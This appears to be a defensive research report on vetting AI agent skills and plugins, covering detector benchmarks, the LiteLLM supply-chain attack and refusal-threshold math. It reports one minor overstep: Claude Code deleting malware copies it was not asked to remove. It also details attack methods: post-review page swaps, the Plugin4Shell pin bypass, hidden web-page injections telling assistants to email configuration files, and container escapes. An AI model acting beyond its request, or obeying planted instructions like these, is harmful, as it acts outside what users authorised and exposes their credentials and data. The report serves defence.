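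A small model that runs on an ordinary company computer can also do well if other software prepares the evidence. This matters to a firm that doesn't want to send its code to an outside provider. In *SKILLLITE*, ordinary programs first collect every sensitive operation in a skill. A small model then works out from SKILL.md what the skill is for and which operations that purpose requires, and judges the evidence. With a compact version of Google's Gemma 4, this method caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones. On the same skills and with the same model, skill-vetter caught 88.2% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 51.1% of the harmless ones.

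On another benchmark, removing the step that established the skill's purpose cut recall from 96.1% to 29.2%, because the model no longer had a purpose to compare operations against. But the model learned that purpose from SKILL.md, which the attacker writes. The bookkeeper's agent can get better evidence of purpose from the request itself.

Recall for the *SKILLLITE* method fell to 73.7% on real skills. The method may have been right not to flag some of the skills it missed, because the test used the skills from Liu and colleagues' survey, many of which Yang and colleagues didn't consider malicious.

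Published detectors tend to do best in tests run by their creators. Wang and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 5% for their detector on 200 skills they had collected. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with five models on their own set of 234 skills, it caught 93.7% of the malicious ones, but its average scores imply that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. Their own detector came first in that comparison, catching 95.2% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagging about 24% of the harmless ones. The November study deserves more weight than these results because Yang and colleagues were comparing other people's detectors.

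Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that GPT-5.4 is quick to flag possible threats. With their detector, GPT-5.4 caught 95.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 89.7% and wrongly flagged 12%.

### Finding vulnerabilities

The strongest evidence that models can understand code comes from searches for accidental flaws. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on twelve core components of Windows. The models had no source code and no hints about where to look, but they could translate the machine code into a more readable form, watch the system with a debugger, and crash a disposable copy of Windows as often as they liked. They found flaws in all twelve components, including 146 that were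 previously unknown and still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

False reports were unlikely to count in this test. An agent had to submit a program that crashed Windows and an explanation of the flaw. The researchers' system reran the program on fresh copies of Windows, and a separate model checked the explanation against the crash. When Kim and colleagues gave that model 30 real crashes with wrong explanations, it rejected all 30.

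Even strong models overlooked flaws in code they had inspected. For 77 of 110 discoveries of unknown flaws, another model had looked at the same function after a similar amount of work but never reported a flaw there. So a clean report from one model doesn't establish that the code is sound, even if the model read it.

Results are much poorer when models can only read. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 known flaws from 290 real software projects. For each flaw, the models received a general description of its type, could run up to 15 commands to read and search the files, and had to name the files responsible. The best system scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right files. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

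Priyanshu and colleagues then showed the models the same projects after the developers had fixed each flaw. Some systems that were good at finding flaws still named files as vulnerable. The researchers scored these as false reports, although a few might have been right, since a project can contain a second flaw of the same type. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested cheaper models on flaws that AI had already discovered, and found that the models reported three or four problems for every known flaw they rediscovered. It didn't establish how many of the extra reports were wrong.

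An agent auditing a skill has an easier search, because many skills are short enough to read in full, while the typical project in Priyanshu and colleagues' test was about four megabytes. But the contrast with the Windows results suggests that an auditor should be able to run suspect code in an isolated environment, which skill-vetter couldn't do in the November study.

Skill at finding bugs would matter most if an attacker planted a backdoor that looked like an honest mistake. The reviewer would have to find the flaw and then decide whether it was deliberate. There seems to be no published 2026 test of frontier models on such backdoors in agents' tools. *MalTool* is only a rough substitute because its attacks aren't disguised as mistakes.

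### Checking settings

Some unsafe settings are easy to recognise from the text of a file, while others depend on what the rest of the system does. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers, measured this difference by manually checking a sample of 294 warnings from its own scanner, of which 56% were correct. The figure was 79% to 93% for problems visible in the text, such as a server that accepts any future version of a package it depends on. It fell to 17% to 24% when the danger depended on later use, such as whether a piece of text ever reached a command line. The survey couldn't estimate how many problems the scanner had missed.

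A language model might do better on the context-dependent problems, since it can follow a value from one file to another. But no one appears to have published comparable tests of frontier models on agents' permission files or on server and cloud account configuration files. A rule that lets the bookkeeper's agent contact any address would probably be easy to spot, but the agent may have to ask which services the firm uses to tell whether the rule is a mistake.

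### The LiteLLM attack

On 24 March 2026, an agent helped uncover a real attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that many programs use to connect to language models. The agent had first explained the attack away several times. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains the conversation between the company's engineer and Claude Code, with some internal details removed.

At 10:52 UTC, somebody uploaded a poisoned version of LiteLLM to the package index PyPI. Six minutes later, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on an engineer's laptop. The server depended on LiteLLM, so the laptop downloaded the poisoned version. The malware was designed to steal passwords and keys, but it had a bug. It ran every time Python started, and each run started Python again, until about 11,000 processes had brought the laptop to a halt. The engineer forced a restart at 11:09 and asked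 Claude Code what had happened.

The engineer had seen commands running code encoded in base64, which turns text into seemingly random characters. Claude replied that the pattern was "not malware" and that programming tools, including Claude Code, often pass code around this way. It suggested a runaway loop as the cause. The engineer then typed in the beginning of the encoded text from a photo of the screen. Claude decoded two lines that loaded standard Python components, and concluded that a Claude Code session had "almost certainly" caused the trouble.

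Claude searched the logs and gave much the same explanation. When asked to continue, it blamed an automatic update to Cursor and recommended turning such updates off. Its timeline for that theory included the real cause, the MCP server's download of LiteLLM at 10:58, but Claude treated it as background.

Claude ran a text search of the installed tools for the encoded string from the photo and found it in a LiteLLM file that runs whenever Python starts. At 11:40, 27 minutes into the investigation, Claude correctly identified the file as malware, listed the credentials the file had probably stolen, and explained why the processes had multiplied.

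When the engineer asked for confirmation, Claude matched the file's first line to the text in the photo. It also said it had deleted the two stored copies, which the engineer's message hadn't asked it to do. Later it found that LiteLLM's public source code had no matching release. At the engineer's request, it downloaded a fresh copy in an isolated environment without running it and found the same file. The engineer then reported the attack to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers, and by 12:04, 72 minutes after the upload, was posting public warnings.

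Claude's first guess was reasonable. Encoded commands are common in such tools, and as the engineer remarked, this laptop was unlikely to be the first to reveal an unknown attack. Claude's mistake was to become more confident on evidence that fitted malware just as well, since both a legitimate script and a malicious one could begin by loading those two components. The engineer didn't mention malware in any published message before the discovery, so what helped was persistence and a search that would have found the source whichever theory was right.

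FutureSearch's engineer suggested that AI companies might train their models to be more alert to such attacks. This is a single incident, though, and it was noticed only because the malware crashed the laptop. By then the malware had probably sent the passwords away. An earlier audit of the MCP server's own code could have found that the server automatically accepted new versions of LiteLLM, the kind of setting that scanners detect fairly reliably. Another project on the same laptop accepted only older versions and was unaffected. The audit wouldn't have found the malware itself, which didn't exist until six minutes before the download.

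## What inspection cannot show, and which other checks can

The fourth premise in the case for auditing is that an agent's checks catch what other checks miss. But an agent that understood every line it read could still approve a malicious tool, because the tool can change after the review, a different copy can run, some of the content may never reach the agent, and a remote server's code isn't available to read. Other checks cover parts of these gaps, though most of them work without regard to what the user asked for.

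### Where a perfect reader still fails

In June 2026 the security company AIR used a test skill called brand-landingpage to demonstrate a change made after review. AIR presented the skill as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a real Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a skill collection on GitHub with about 36,000 stars, and a maintainer accepted it a few days later. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

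*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious line in the skill's main file. The agent's instructions are to consult Stitch's online documentation, treat it as "the ground truth", install the software if it is missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same guide for a new product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

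At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one instructing agents to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to AIR, which counted about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a motive to report a large one because it was launching its own skill marketplace. But the method works at any scale, because the scanners checked only the files in the package.

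The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills had to change the skills themselves, so a reviewer who compared the old and new files would have seen the difference. But AIR never touched its skill after submitting it, so even a perfect audit of the folder would have given the same result before and after the swap.

Marketplaces try to prevent swaps by pinning, which means recording the exact version of a plugin that somebody reviewed and having the harness install only that version. The record is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code in Git, the standard version-tracking system. In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell that defeated pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

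*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on plugins pinned to a commit hash. Git lets developers name branches of their code, and a branch name can look just like a commit hash. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository creates a branch named after the pinned hash, fills it with different code and makes it the default. When the harness requests the hash, Git finds both a branch and a snapshot with that name and uses the branch. The harness then installs the attacker's code but reports that it installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this fault. It fetched the right snapshot but could then switch to a branch with a misleading name.

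Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace an installed, harmless plugin without the user doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google declined to fix it because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

The marketplace's reviewer read a copy of the plugin that never ran. An agent can do better by reading the plugin's files on the user's own disk, which contain the attacker's code. But it may read them too late, because a plugin can contain hooks that run as soon as a session starts, before the model has read anything.

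Attackers can also hide content from reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes how this happens in skills, and is part of a series for which the company analysed 35,878 skills. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows how it can work on a web page. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants, including ones to email configuration files to an outside address and to say that the £52 subscription was free. One instruction was in plain view, and the other five were in white text on a white background, a one-pixel element, a block that browsers don't display, a comment in the page's code, and an image's description.

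Models usually receive a web page through an extractor, a program that keeps the text and discards the formatting. The extractor kept four of the six instructions and presented them as ordinary text, like the collection days. It dropped the comment and the image description, so they never reached the model. A person looking at the page would have seen one instruction, so neither the person nor the model would have had all six.

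Skill files allow similar tricks. A comment in a Markdown file is hidden in the formatted version that people read on GitHub but stays in the raw text that an agent loads, so the agent can check text that those people don't see. But an agent that relies on an extractor or summarizer can only audit what that program passes on.

An agent can inspect even less of a remote tool. Suppose the payroll agent looks up tax codes through a service on somebody else's computer. The agent can see the service's description and replies, but not its code. Testing the service on questions with known answers would show whether it calculates properly, but not whether it keeps a copy of everything it receives. The service's owner can also change the code at any time, or run different code for different customers. The agent can still decide how much data to send.

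### Inspecting tools with other tools

An agent can't avoid relying on some of its tools, including the one it reads files with. A compromised file reader could return a clean version of a malicious skill. To inspect the file reader, the agent would need to use the file reader itself or a shell command, and the shell command depends on the operating system.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave the classic version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next one.

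Thompson started with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra code, which it also prints.

He then showed that a compiler can contain information that has disappeared from its source. C programmers write some characters as codes, such as \n for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept \v for a vertical tab. The compiler doesn't recognise \v yet, so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The new one recognises \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler writes it into the machine code of the next.

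The attack combines the two ideas. An attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and builds a back door into it, so that it accepts a secret password as well as the real ones. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this code, so the attacker adds more, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result, reproducing itself as the self-printing program does. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it and restores the clean source. Whenever somebody builds a new compiler from the clean source, the installed one puts the additions back, so the login program still gets a back door that appears in no source code.

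Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He added that an attacker could have done the same with any program that handles other programs, or even with the hardware. A compromised harness could show an agent clean text for every file it opens, including the harness's own files. If the agent then used that harness to build the harness's next version, the attack would be nearly identical to the one Thompson described.

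David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His method needs a second compiler from a different source. Here *s* is the clean source code, *A* is the installed compiler that supposedly came from it, *T* is the second compiler, and *A(s)* is the machine code that *A* produces from *s*.

1. Compile *s* with *T*. This gives a new compiler, *X* = *T(s)*.
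2. Compile *s* with *X*, which gives *X(s)*.
3. Compile *s* with *A*, which gives *A(s)*.
4. Check that *X(s)*, *A(s)* and *A* are identical, bit for bit.

If *A* has not been tampered with, *X* and *A* are two translations of the same program. Their machine code will differ because different compilers produced them, but they should produce the same output from the same input, so *X(s)* and *A(s)* should match. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, it will insert them into *A(s)*. *T* didn't put any in *X*, so *X(s)* won't contain them and the two results will differ.

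Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one, which failed the comparison. One assumption is that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Another is that *T* translates *s* faithfully, though it can otherwise be slow, old or even malicious. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless.

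An agent can apply Wheeler's idea by checking the same thing in two ways that share as few parts as possible. To check that it is reading the skill that will run, it could have a separate program hash the folder and compare the result with a hash the publisher lists elsewhere. It could also fetch a linked page from another network, since a server can show different visitors different things. To check the payroll skill's script, someone could run it on invented salaries in an isolated environment, have the operating system record every connection, and compare that record with the message "Validation passed".

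Claude downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM into an isolated environment and found the same file there as on the infected laptop. The malware could in principle have altered the laptop's search tools, but that couldn't explain the file in the fresh copy.

Using two routes helps less when both have the same weak point. Two models that read Saxton's page through the same extractor would both miss the comment and the image description. Similarly, an agent that had already accepted a malicious instruction might misjudge the evidence from either route.

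### Checks that do not depend on the agent's judgment

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent security and concludes that agents are safer when the surrounding system enforces explicit boundaries than when those boundaries depend on prompt instructions alone. The table compares eight checks that don't require the agent to suspect anything.

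| Check | Which limits of reading it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified version pinning | Changes to the tool's files; the wrong copy | Linked pages, remote code, and faults in the approved version |
| Signatures | Copies that somebody altered after signing | Dishonest publishers, stolen keys, linked pages |
| Isolation | Damage to the rest of the computer from local code that changed or that nobody read | Misuse of whatever is inside the isolated environment; remote code |
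| Least privilege | Reduces the harm from all four, including remote code | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Network limits | Uploads and downloads by hidden or changed local code | Data sent through an approved address |
| System-level traces | Actions of local code that never appear in the agent's text | Remote code; attacks that work only through text |
| Separate reviewer | Changed or hidden content, if it receives what the agent will receive | Content it doesn't receive; attacks adjusted until they pass |
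| Human approval | May catch an odd destination, remote or local, that the user can recognise | Details missing from the request for approval |

Verified pinning fixes Plugin4Shell with one additional step, in which the harness checks which snapshot is on the disk and stops if it isn't the pinned one. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that a marketplace can't fully do this for the user, because the harness performs the installation. Pinning also depends on someone recording a version. In the setup that Kapner's article for Red Hat (2026) describes, plugin updates have no pinned version or hash, and anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

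Pinning would not have stopped AIR's test skill, because the skill's own files never changed. It also delays security fixes until somebody approves a new version. That delay seems worth accepting for a tool with access to passwords. On the laptop that LiteLLM's malware infected, the project that accepted only older versions was unaffected.

A signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. The security company Snyk found that ClawHub had no code signing and that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. Signing alone would not have exposed the fake Paperclip skills, because the attacker could have signed them with their own valid key. Users would have needed to know which key belonged to the real Paperclip. Signatures help more when an attacker takes over an honest author's repository but doesn't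 get the author's key. AIR says that takeovers of this kind affected 925 skills already in use.

Isolation, least privilege and network limits protect against the hidden payroll script even if everyone believes the script is harmless. In the plugin arrangement Kapner describes, every component has all of the user's permissions. A skill can run a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact a server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin. A stricter harness would let the payroll skill read only one file and make no network connections.

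These restrictions must still let the skill do its task. If the firm lets the skill reach a cloud storage company that the firm also uses, an attacker with an account there may be able to receive the file. A remote tax-code service also needs some information, so least privilege would mean sending it the relevant codes without names or salaries. Isolation can also fail, and King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* that capable agents can escape from containers through poor configuration, excessive privileges or software flaws.

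King and colleagues also most directly compared an agent's own evidence with evidence from the operating system. They recorded 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 worked with real tools. In some sessions, they had first tampered with a tool or planted a malicious file, web page or prompt. For each session they kept the text around the agent (the user's request, the tool descriptions and the full transcript) and a trace of what the programs did, such as opening files, starting other programs and making connections. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to identify the attacks from the text, the trace or both.

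The table gives average scores for some of the attacks. A score is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Text around the agent | System trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Redirecting data to another address | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
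| Planting references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The attack that copies credentials into a log resembles the hidden payroll script, because neither the reading nor the copying appears in the transcript. Detectors given only the text did little better than guessing, so an agent that saw the same text would probably have struggled too. Planted references gave the opposite result, because they change what the model reads while the programs involved do nothing unusual.

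These scores come from detectors that had already seen examples of each kind of attack. On kinds they hadn't seen, the best detector still scored 0.922 from the trace alone, but a standard set of security rules designed for servers scored only 0.572. The detectors also examined only finished sessions, so in this form a trace would reveal the payroll theft but not prevent it. The trace covers only programs inside the container, so it would show data leaving for a remote service but not what the service did with it.

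A separate reviewer can read a skill without being in the middle of a task. VirusTotal (2026) added one in February that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's main file and everything that file refers to within the package. It then summarises what the skill does, regardless of how the skill is described. If such a reviewer has no tools that can change anything, a malicious instruction can distort its report but can't make it upload a file.

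The timing of the review matters as much as the reviewer. AIR's skill got through because the scanners ran once, before the swap. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead places a reviewer between the agent and its MCP servers to check skill content on its way to the agent. The reviewer searches for 530 patterns, including commands that read passwords and clusters of invisible characters. When it finds a match, it gives a language model the surrounding text, and can then block the skill or set it aside for a person to examine. It caught 76.9% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of harmless ones, but the test assumed an attacker who didn't know about the reviewer.

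That assumption is generous. The Hacker News reports that another security company, Trail of Bits, got malicious skills past the detectors of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, and concluded that attackers can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. About two thirds of the files in the SkillGate test matched no pattern, so the model never read them. A skill worded as politely as AIR's might well be among them. Reviewers can also have permissive settings. A tool that VirusTotal (2026) described in June lets the agent continue by default if the tool can't reach VirusTotal. Even with blocking turned on, it stops only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged, so changing a single character would get a file past it.

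Human approval adds knowledge that the other checks don't provide, since the bookkeeper may recognise the firm's own payroll checker. But the maintainer who accepted AIR's skill and the users who installed it all approved it, and none of them could have seen the later version of the page. Approval when the file is about to be uploaded would be better informed, if the request showed the file and its destination and the bookkeeper hadn't already tired of such requests.

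### What the agent sees at the moment of use

Pins, sandboxes and hub scanners operate without access to the bookkeeper's request. The agent has both the request and the call it is about to make, so it can check whether summarizing the payroll requires sending the salaries anywhere.

In AIR's test, the agents were also the only readers certain to see the malicious page, since they had to open it to follow its instructions. Building the web page the user had asked for didn't require sending the user's email address to a stranger. But the skill had told the agents to expect an installation, so an instruction to download and run a script would have looked like the next step. AIR counted the agents that ran the script but not those that refused, so its test doesn't show how often agents noticed something was wrong.

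Pillar Security, another vendor, describes an attack in which an agent did notice. A hostile AI agent was attacking popular projects on GitHub, one of which used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced that project's configuration file with instructions meant to turn Claude Code against the project. Claude Code detected and refused them within 82 seconds. According to Pillar, this was the only check in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress. The attacker later published an editor extension that started several coding agents with relaxed permission checks and told them to collect passwords and keys. An agent's refusal is useful, but a firm would be unwise to remove the other barriers and rely on it alone.

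A monitor could make the same comparison if the harness gave it the whole conversation. King and colleagues' detectors scored 0.906 on planted references using only the request and the transcript. Some of the agent's advantage therefore comes from the evidence it has, and a firm can share that evidence with a second model that has no task to finish. A monitor can block the upload, but the agent can also skip the step, finish the totals another way and ask the bookkeeper about the address.

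The premise holds for the payroll skill whose upload step is written in plain English, especially if the sandbox has to allow some uploads. For the version with the hidden script, a network limit is better protection.

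## False alarms, and when to flag or refuse

The fifth premise in the case for auditing is that false alarms do less harm than auditing prevents. Most alarms about public skills will be false, even from a good auditor, because so few skills are malicious. But a false alarm may take the bookkeeper a minute to deal with, while a stolen payroll may cost the firm thousands. The premise holds fairly well for flagging a skill or leaving out one doubtful step. It is weaker for refusing a whole task, and for flagging once people get so many flags that they stop reading them.

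### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent audited all 98,380 skills in the January 2026 survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who judged 157 of them malicious. Suppose the agent also had the error rates of the best detector Yang and colleagues tested, which caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 6,188 | 6,334 |
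| Passed | 11 | 92,035 | 92,046 |
| Total | 157 | 98,223 | 98,380 |

Only 146 of the 6,334 alarms, or 2.3%, would be true. The agent would raise about 42 false alarms for each real one. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The audit would still be informative. About one skill in 627 is malicious overall, compared with one in 43 among flagged skills and about one in 8,400 among those that pass. For half the alarms to be true at this base rate, the agent could wrongly flag at most about one harmless skill in 670.

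Other tests suggest that 6.3% is optimistic for many scanners. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At the survey's base rate, that would mean more than 370 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared four detectors on skills from sources held out of training. A simple word-count classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, in a different setting, flagged only 1.1% of the harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so its alarms were evidence that a skill was harmless.

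Scanners on real hubs produce many warnings. Yang and colleagues collected the security reports that ClawHub publishes and found that one of its scanners, NVIDIA's skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,500 skills with usable reports. It reported at least a low-risk problem in 91.4%. Even if 12% of the hub were malicious, as Koi found in February 2026, and skillspector had caught all of those skills, it would still have advised against about 38% of the harmless ones. Users would have to give up much of the hub to get any protection from this advice.

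### Where the skill came from, and a second check

The base rate should describe skills like the one the agent is auditing, not skills in general. The table applies the same error rates to different sources. The first and last rows use invented base rates to show the range.

| Source | Malicious before the audit | Alarms that are true | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | 0.01% | 0.15% | 677 |
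| January survey, as Yang and colleagues relabelled it | 0.10% | 1.4% | 70 |
| January survey, original labels | 0.16% | 2.3% | 42 |
| ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | 12% | 67% | 0.5 |
| A very dangerous source | 20% | 79% | 0.3 |

The same warning can thus be almost certainly false for a colleague's skill and probably true for a stranger's. An agent that ignores where a skill came from will either bother people about their own work or be too lenient with skills from a hub under attack. But the agent can rely on a skill's source only as far as it can verify it, and the fake Paperclip skills depended on people mistaking one publisher for another.

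A second check can help almost as much. Suppose a second auditor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the agent raises an alarm only when both auditors flag a skill, it will flag about 136 malicious skills and 390 harmless ones. About one in four alarms would then be true, instead of one in 43, but the agent would miss ten more attacks.

The assumption that two auditors make independent errors is weak, because detectors often flag harmless skills for the same reasons, such as a login key that the skill needs for its job. If the second auditor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, only about 4% of the joint alarms would be true. Asking a second model the same question about the same file could easily produce this overlap. A test run on invented salaries would give more independent evidence.

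In one collection of real skills, few alarms were false when two detectors agreed. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reviewed the skills that its detectors had flagged and found only 3 false alarms among the 133 flagged by both. Of the 27 false alarms in total, 20 were skills that only the main detector had flagged. These counts put security-testing tools in a separate category, neither false alarms nor hidden attacks, so a user who needed such a tool might count more false alarms.

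Requiring agreement can also discard most of the real warnings if the scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) studied three scanners used on the hub and found that 81.9% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while skillspector raised advisories for 6.8%. An agent that waited for both scanners to flag a skill would have missed nearly all of these. Agreement was also rare on skills.sh, where *Context Matters* (2026) found that all five scanners agreed in flagging only 33 of 27,111 skills.

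### When refusing is worth the cost

Whether an alarm justifies a refusal depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the skill is malicious, given everything the agent knows. Let *C* be the cost of refusing a sound tool and *L* the loss from running a bad one. Refusing is a mistake only if the skill is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Running the skill has an expected cost of *pL*. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

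*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Suppose the bookkeeper must spend $100 worth of time doing the work by hand if there is no summary, and a leak of everyone's salary would cost the firm $20,000. The threshold is 100 ÷ 20,100, or about 0.5%. An ordinary alarm about a public skill has a 2.3% chance of being true, which is well above the threshold. Running the skill would cost $461 on average and refusing it would cost $98, so the agent should refuse even though the skill is probably harmless.

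The premise about false alarms is the same comparison made over many skills. If each of the 6,334 flagged skills in the survey stood for one such job and the agent refused them all, the 6,188 mistaken refusals would cost about $619,000 and the 146 correct ones would save about $2.9 million. There are about 42 false alarms for each real one, so refusing saves money whenever a theft costs more than about 42 times as much as a mistaken refusal.

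That condition fails in ordinary situations too. If staff must be paid today and a missing summary would delay their wages, a mistaken refusal might cost $2,000. The threshold then rises to 9.1%, so an alarm that implies a 2.3% chance of a bad skill no longer justifies refusing. Other defences also raise the threshold, because *L* should include only the losses that refusing would prevent. If network limits would stop nine out of ten such uploads anyway, the expected loss from running a bad skill falls to $2,000. With the original $100 cost of refusing, the threshold becomes 4.8%.

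The 2.3% is an average over all alarms, including those about skills that log in to their own service. An agent that has read the payroll skill's upload step has stronger evidence and should put the probability well above 2.3%, unless it finds that the firm owns the address.

Irreversible steps lower the threshold for refusing because they increase *L*. If a doubtful step only reorders the rows of a spreadsheet that has a backup, undoing the damage might cost $50, and with *C* at $100 the agent should refuse only if the skill is more than 67% likely to be malicious. An uploaded payroll can't be taken back, so *L* is higher. A refusal is usually reversible, since the agent can upload the file ten minutes later if the bookkeeper confirms the address, and *C* is then only the cost of the delay.

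### Refusing a step, a component or a task

An agent can refuse a step (skipping the upload), a component (not using the skill) or the whole task (giving the bookkeeper no summary). If the loss is still $20,000, invented but plausible costs for these refusals give very different thresholds.

| What the agent refuses | Cost if the skill is sound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The upload | $5 | 0.02% |
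| The skill | $20 | 0.10% |
| The summary | $100 | 0.50% |
| The summary, on payday | $2,000 | 9.1% |

In the payroll case, the agent needs very little evidence to skip the upload. But the table assumes that each refusal would prevent the whole loss, and refusing one step may not. If the agent skips the upload because it thinks the author is a thief, it should set the whole skill aside, since the script that adds up the columns may contain a second upload. If it skips the upload only because the task doesn't need it, it can reasonably keep using the rest.

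The agent also has to report whatever it leaves out. A bookkeeper may send the file to the bank because they believe the firm's checker has validated it.

### Asking first

Asking the bookkeeper costs less than refusing the task, so the agent should do it on weaker evidence. Let *F* be the cost of a question and *h* the share of malicious steps that the bookkeeper would stop when asked. For simplicity, assume the bookkeeper never stops a harmless one. Asking is then better than running the step when *F* is less than *phL*, or

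*p* > *F* ÷ (*hL*).

Suppose asking the bookkeeper takes a minute, worth $1, and the bookkeeper would stop 90% of malicious uploads. The agent should then ask when the probability of an attack is between about 0.006% and 4.7%. Above that range, it should refuse the summary, because the attacks the bookkeeper would miss cost more than the refusal. If an alarm puts the probability at 2.3%, the agent should ask. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the same pattern for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment when a disease is very unlikely, treat when it is likely enough, and order a test in between.

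Whether to ask or refuse depends heavily on *h*, the share of malicious uploads the bookkeeper would stop. If *h* is only 13.6%, the threshold for refusing rather than asking drops from 4.7% to about 0.6%. The agent should then refuse after the same 2.3% alarm, because asking someone who isn't reading gives little protection. Asking is also a worse option at night, when the work may have to wait until morning for an answer.

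### What warnings do to people

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through the work, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

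The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better when their own firm's payroll is at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for making the classifier the default. Even so, a lack of personal stake does not easily explain the decline during a session, because it would have affected the first request as much as the fiftieth.

James Bliss and colleagues gave people a task to do while alarms sounded, and varied how many of the alarms were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, 1995). Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If this held when only 2.3% of alarms were true, people would act on about one alarm in 43, and would miss nearly every attack unless they could tell from the alarms which were real.

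Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it doesn't. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007) that false alarms damaged both, whereas missed alarms mainly damaged reliance. So a bookkeeper who has had a dozen false alarms may ignore the next flag and also stop trusting that unflagged skills are safe.

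Figures from real use of agents are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so careful reviewers would also approve most of them. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more informative, because it suggests that they do read proposals worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

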